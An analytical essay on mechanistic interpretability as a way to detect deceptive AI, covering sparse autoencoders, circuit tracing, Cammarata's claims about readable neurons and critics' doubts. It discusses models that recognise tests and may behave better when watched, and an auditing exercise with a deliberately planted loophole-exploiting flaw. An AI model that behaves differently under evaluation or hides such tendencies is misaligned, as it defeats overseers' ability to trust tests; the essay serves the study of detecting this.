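A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and one that does believe it may behave no differently. The figure is therefore not evidence of deception, but it could mean that testers learn much less from their tests. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests with no bad behaviour would normally put the true rate of bad behaviour below about 0.3%. If only the 40 tests in which the model did not consider an evaluation resemble ordinary use, that limit rises to about 7%, and testers would need 25,000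 tests to bring it back to 0.3%. This calculation also assumes that the model mentions a test whenever it suspects one.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), another report from the institute, draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. It considers how people audit a model before deployment, monitor it in use and investigate incidents, and how all of this may become harder. More realistic tests would help with audits for a while, but developers would have to keep improving them as models got better at recognising when they are being tested. A method that examines a model's internals could avoid this problem, if it works.

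### Why single neurons were hard to read

Researchers who look inside a network need parts they can interpret, and the obvious candidates are its neurons, the small units in its layers. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found that some neurons in image models had clear meanings. In Amodei's example, a neuron that detects cars combines several visual signals, including those from wheel detectors that respond to the area below the car.

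When Anthropic's researchers began studying language models in 2021, they found a few neurons like this, but most responded to unrelated words and ideas. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept.

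Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so neuron 1 has no single meaning. Three neurons form only three pairs, but 100 neurons form 4,950, which is why a network can represent so many concepts this way.

The drawback is interference. If a text mentions a cat and a chair, all three neurons fire, and it looks as if the text also mentions bread. This matters little if the concepts are rare. If each appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about 0.03% of texts.

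### Recovering the concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the mixed concepts. Researchers run a large amount of text through the original model and record the activity of a group of its neurons as a list of numbers, x. In a common version, the autoencoder turns x into a much longer list, f, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in f is the strength of one candidate concept, and each column of D is the pattern of neuron activity that goes with it, scaled to have length 1. Training looks for the W, b, D and c that minimise

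|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the numbers in f).

The squared term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds x. The other term penalises it for using many concepts at once, and λ sets the size of that penalty.

In the three-neuron example, a text about a cat gives x = (1, 1, 0). The autoencoder could represent this with one candidate for each active neuron, each with strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. It could also use a single candidate for "neurons 1 and 2 together", which corresponds to "cat", with strength √2 and a penalty of about 1.4λ. Both rebuild x perfectly, so training favors the single candidate because its penalty is lower.

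Researchers call the resulting concepts features. According to Amodei, Anthropic found features as subtle as literal or figurative hesitation and kinds of music that express discontent. It found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used an AI system to work out what they meant. But he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be 3% at most.

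Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature and see what changes. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Such a test is better evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the feature affects the output, but the feature could still have other effects that nobody noticed.

### From Dallas to Austin

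Researchers trace circuits, which are groups of features that affect one another, to learn how a model gets from a question to an answer. A list of features doesn't show this. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A circuit for location leads from the feature for Dallas to the one for Texas, and another leads from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas, capitals and Austin would give the same answer, so researchers couldn't identify these steps from the answer alone.

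Some circuits have surprised the researchers who traced them. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes an experiment in which Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Anthropic's researchers expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the next line, but they found that words such as "rabbit" were active inside the model before it began that line.

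In 2025, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, and had done so by hand. Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Finding a model's plan for a rhyme is far from finding a dangerous tendency, but Amodei described an exercise that came closer. One team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability.

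Anthropic's paper on the exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), reports that three of the four teams found the flaw. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the team that failed could only chat with the model. This suggests that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability and how much from the training data. The teams also knew the model had a flaw, whereas inspectors of a new model would not know whether it had one.

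Amodei hoped examining a model's internals would eventually become a routine check before release, much as a doctor uses a brain scan. He compared the scan to a test set and warned developers against training a model on its results. Suppose a scan misses a deceptive model one time in ten. If a developer makes ten changes that leave the model just as deceptive, and rescans it after each, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one version passes, assuming the misses are independent. A scan that is fairly reliable the first time can therefore become unreliable if the developer keeps changing the model until it passes.

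Anthropic has already used interpretability in some of its assessments. Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers looked for internal activity associated with the model recognising a test. According to the model's system card, a report published with the model, they suppressed this activity and repeated some of their tests, and bad behaviour became somewhat more common in some cases. This seems particularly useful because it tests how much a model's good behaviour depends on suspecting a test. But the suppression could have disturbed something else in the model, so the results give only a rough indication of how the model would behave in ordinary use.

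By 2026, such assessments used a wider range of techniques. Astral Codex Ten's guide was loosely inspired by a list of concepts that followed the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. Wider use does not show how many serious flaws the techniques would miss.

### Doubts about the whole approach

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the programme was a mistake. They doubted that anyone could reduce the behaviour of such a complex system to mechanisms simple enough for a person to understand. They preferred to begin with broad patterns of activity across a network rather than with its smallest parts.

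Results from sparse autoencoders give this objection some support. Astral Codex Ten recounts that by 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on very simple models were failing on real ones. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to text with no logical connection to God. The usual summary scores for an autoencoder also often can't show whether its features reflect what the network learned in training, a problem similar to the one that sanity checks exposed in saliency maps.

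Attempts to detect lies with these features generally did no better than simpler methods, such as linear probes. To detect text about cats with a linear probe, researchers average a network's activity over many texts about cats, then check how closely its activity on a new text matches that pattern. This requires no theory of how the network works, which supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's position. But a probe for deception requires reliable examples of a model deceiving people, and Amodei complained that nobody had good examples from real use. A probe trained on staged lies might miss the lies models tell in real use, which matter most.

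Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a narrower objection in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He thought interpretability was worth having as one of several safeguards but did not expect it to detect deception reliably by itself. Researchers who find nothing suspicious in the parts of a model they understand can't rule out deception in the rest.

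Nanda's position seems easier to defend. If behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a scan also misses 20%, together they miss only 4%, provided their failures are independent. A second set of behavioural tests would probably add less, because a model that recognises one test is likely to recognise others. So even a mediocre scan could be valuable if it fails for different reasons. Developers would still have to avoid trusting it too much, and Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

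### Whether neurons were readable all along

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that challenged the reason for using sparse autoencoders. He argued that most neurons in modern language models have one central meaning, which researchers had missed because their tools and explanations were poor. Cammarata had helped to create the view he was challenging. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he coauthored a 2020 paper on the circuits of image models and started OpenAI's automated interpretability project three years later.

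His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as a clear case of one neuron responding to unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks both share a V shape, since the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

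Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts to respond to related things, then to things related to those. One language neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might conclude that the neuron combined two unrelated ideas.

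A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had made the related point that a network might track the entropy of a physical system, and a researcher who knew little thermodynamics might see no pattern in what it tracked. This is a fair warning against assuming that a neuron has no clear meaning just because nobody has found one. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a person who looks hard enough can probably think of something that almost any set of examples has in common. A proposed meaning is more convincing if it also predicts how the neuron responds to new examples.

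### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's numbers come from two language models. One is GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of them in 2023, but that with modern AI tools he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The other is Qwen3-32B, a much newer model. Its neurons can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata assessed these "poles" separately. He estimated that about 90% of the poles had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

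In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and the standard changed between them. In the 2023 project, a neuron counted only if a short explanation accounted for roughly half or more of the variation in its activity. A neuron whose main job accounts for 40% of its activity would fail that test but could still count as having one main job.

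The GPT-2 XL figures are a better comparison because they concern the same model. With a sample of 500, the margin of error around 70% is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. But the looser standard must account for some of it, and the published figures don't show how much.

If Cammarata is right, Amodei's aim becomes more practical. Researchers could study the neurons directly, without first training an autoencoder to separate mixed concepts and checking that it had done so correctly. Cammarata also thinks that larger models have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that each neuron people understand helps them understand the others, as in a crossword. He therefore suggests that mapping a whole network may be easier than finding something like "deception" among neurons nobody has explained. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something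 Grown* adds that AI agents could do much of this work, making it possible on a very large scale.

Cammarata calls his strongest claim, that this might be most of what people need, highly speculative. The language-model audit is preliminary, and he has promised a companion paper with more detail, including results for models with trillions of parameters.

Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thought Cammarata was too generous about what counts as a single meaning, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also worried that understanding individual neurons would not guarantee a full understanding of the model. In an example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

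The example is deliberately silly, but the objection would hold even if every neuron had a perfectly clear meaning. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and a plan could involve many more than two neurons. In Lipton's terms, Cammarata's result would make networks much more decomposable but no more simulatable.

The unexplained two to four per cent may also matter. It amounts to 20,000 to 40,000 poles in every million, and if dangerous behaviour involved unusual neurons, it might depend on the ones that researchers had not explained.

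### The neurons behind "Scar" and "Simba"

Cammarata's essay also includes a demonstration with a riddle about *The Lion King*. Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar", but when the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons connected with the film, it answered "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. This is good evidence that the group affects the answer, but it doesn't show that all 18 neurons are necessary or that no other neurons could have the same effect.

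Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, investigated this with smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Each question took two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the neurons' activity from the first step alone, where the right answer in this example is "Simba", into the full question.

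This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activity of 12 random neurons never did. A few of the selected neurons were usually enough. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest group that worked had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer. A researcher who found one of these groups might wrongly conclude that it was the only part of the network responsible.

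Yavuz got a more worrying result on a simpler task, in which a small model had to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, the 12 neurons seemed to help the model find the answer. But almost nothing changed when Yavuz replaced their activity with that from other capital questions. The neurons were about equally active whatever the question, so they apparently supplied something the model always needed, with no evidence that they held information about any particular capital.

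Yavuz's study suggests that a comparison with random neurons is too weak a check, though Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons and does not claim to refute Goodfire's result. Researchers who suspect a model of deception would also want to know whether the neurons they have found are active in the same way when the model is honest.

### Where the 2027 goal stands

Anthropic's goal still looks distant, and its target year begins in less than a month. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, the company has about twelve months left. Barez and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly. Cammarata's results could speed up the work if they hold, but he has not yet shown that people can use readable neurons to find most of a model's problems.

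It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had succeeded. Nobody knows how many problems a new model has, so nobody can calculate what share of them a method finds. Researchers could plant 50 different flaws and count how many other teams discover. If the teams found 45, the detection rate for flaws of that kind would probably lie between 78% and 97%, but natural flaws might be harder to find than planted ones. "Most" is also a low standard for the danger that worried Amodei, because a method could find nine out of ten problems and still miss a model's tendency to deceive.
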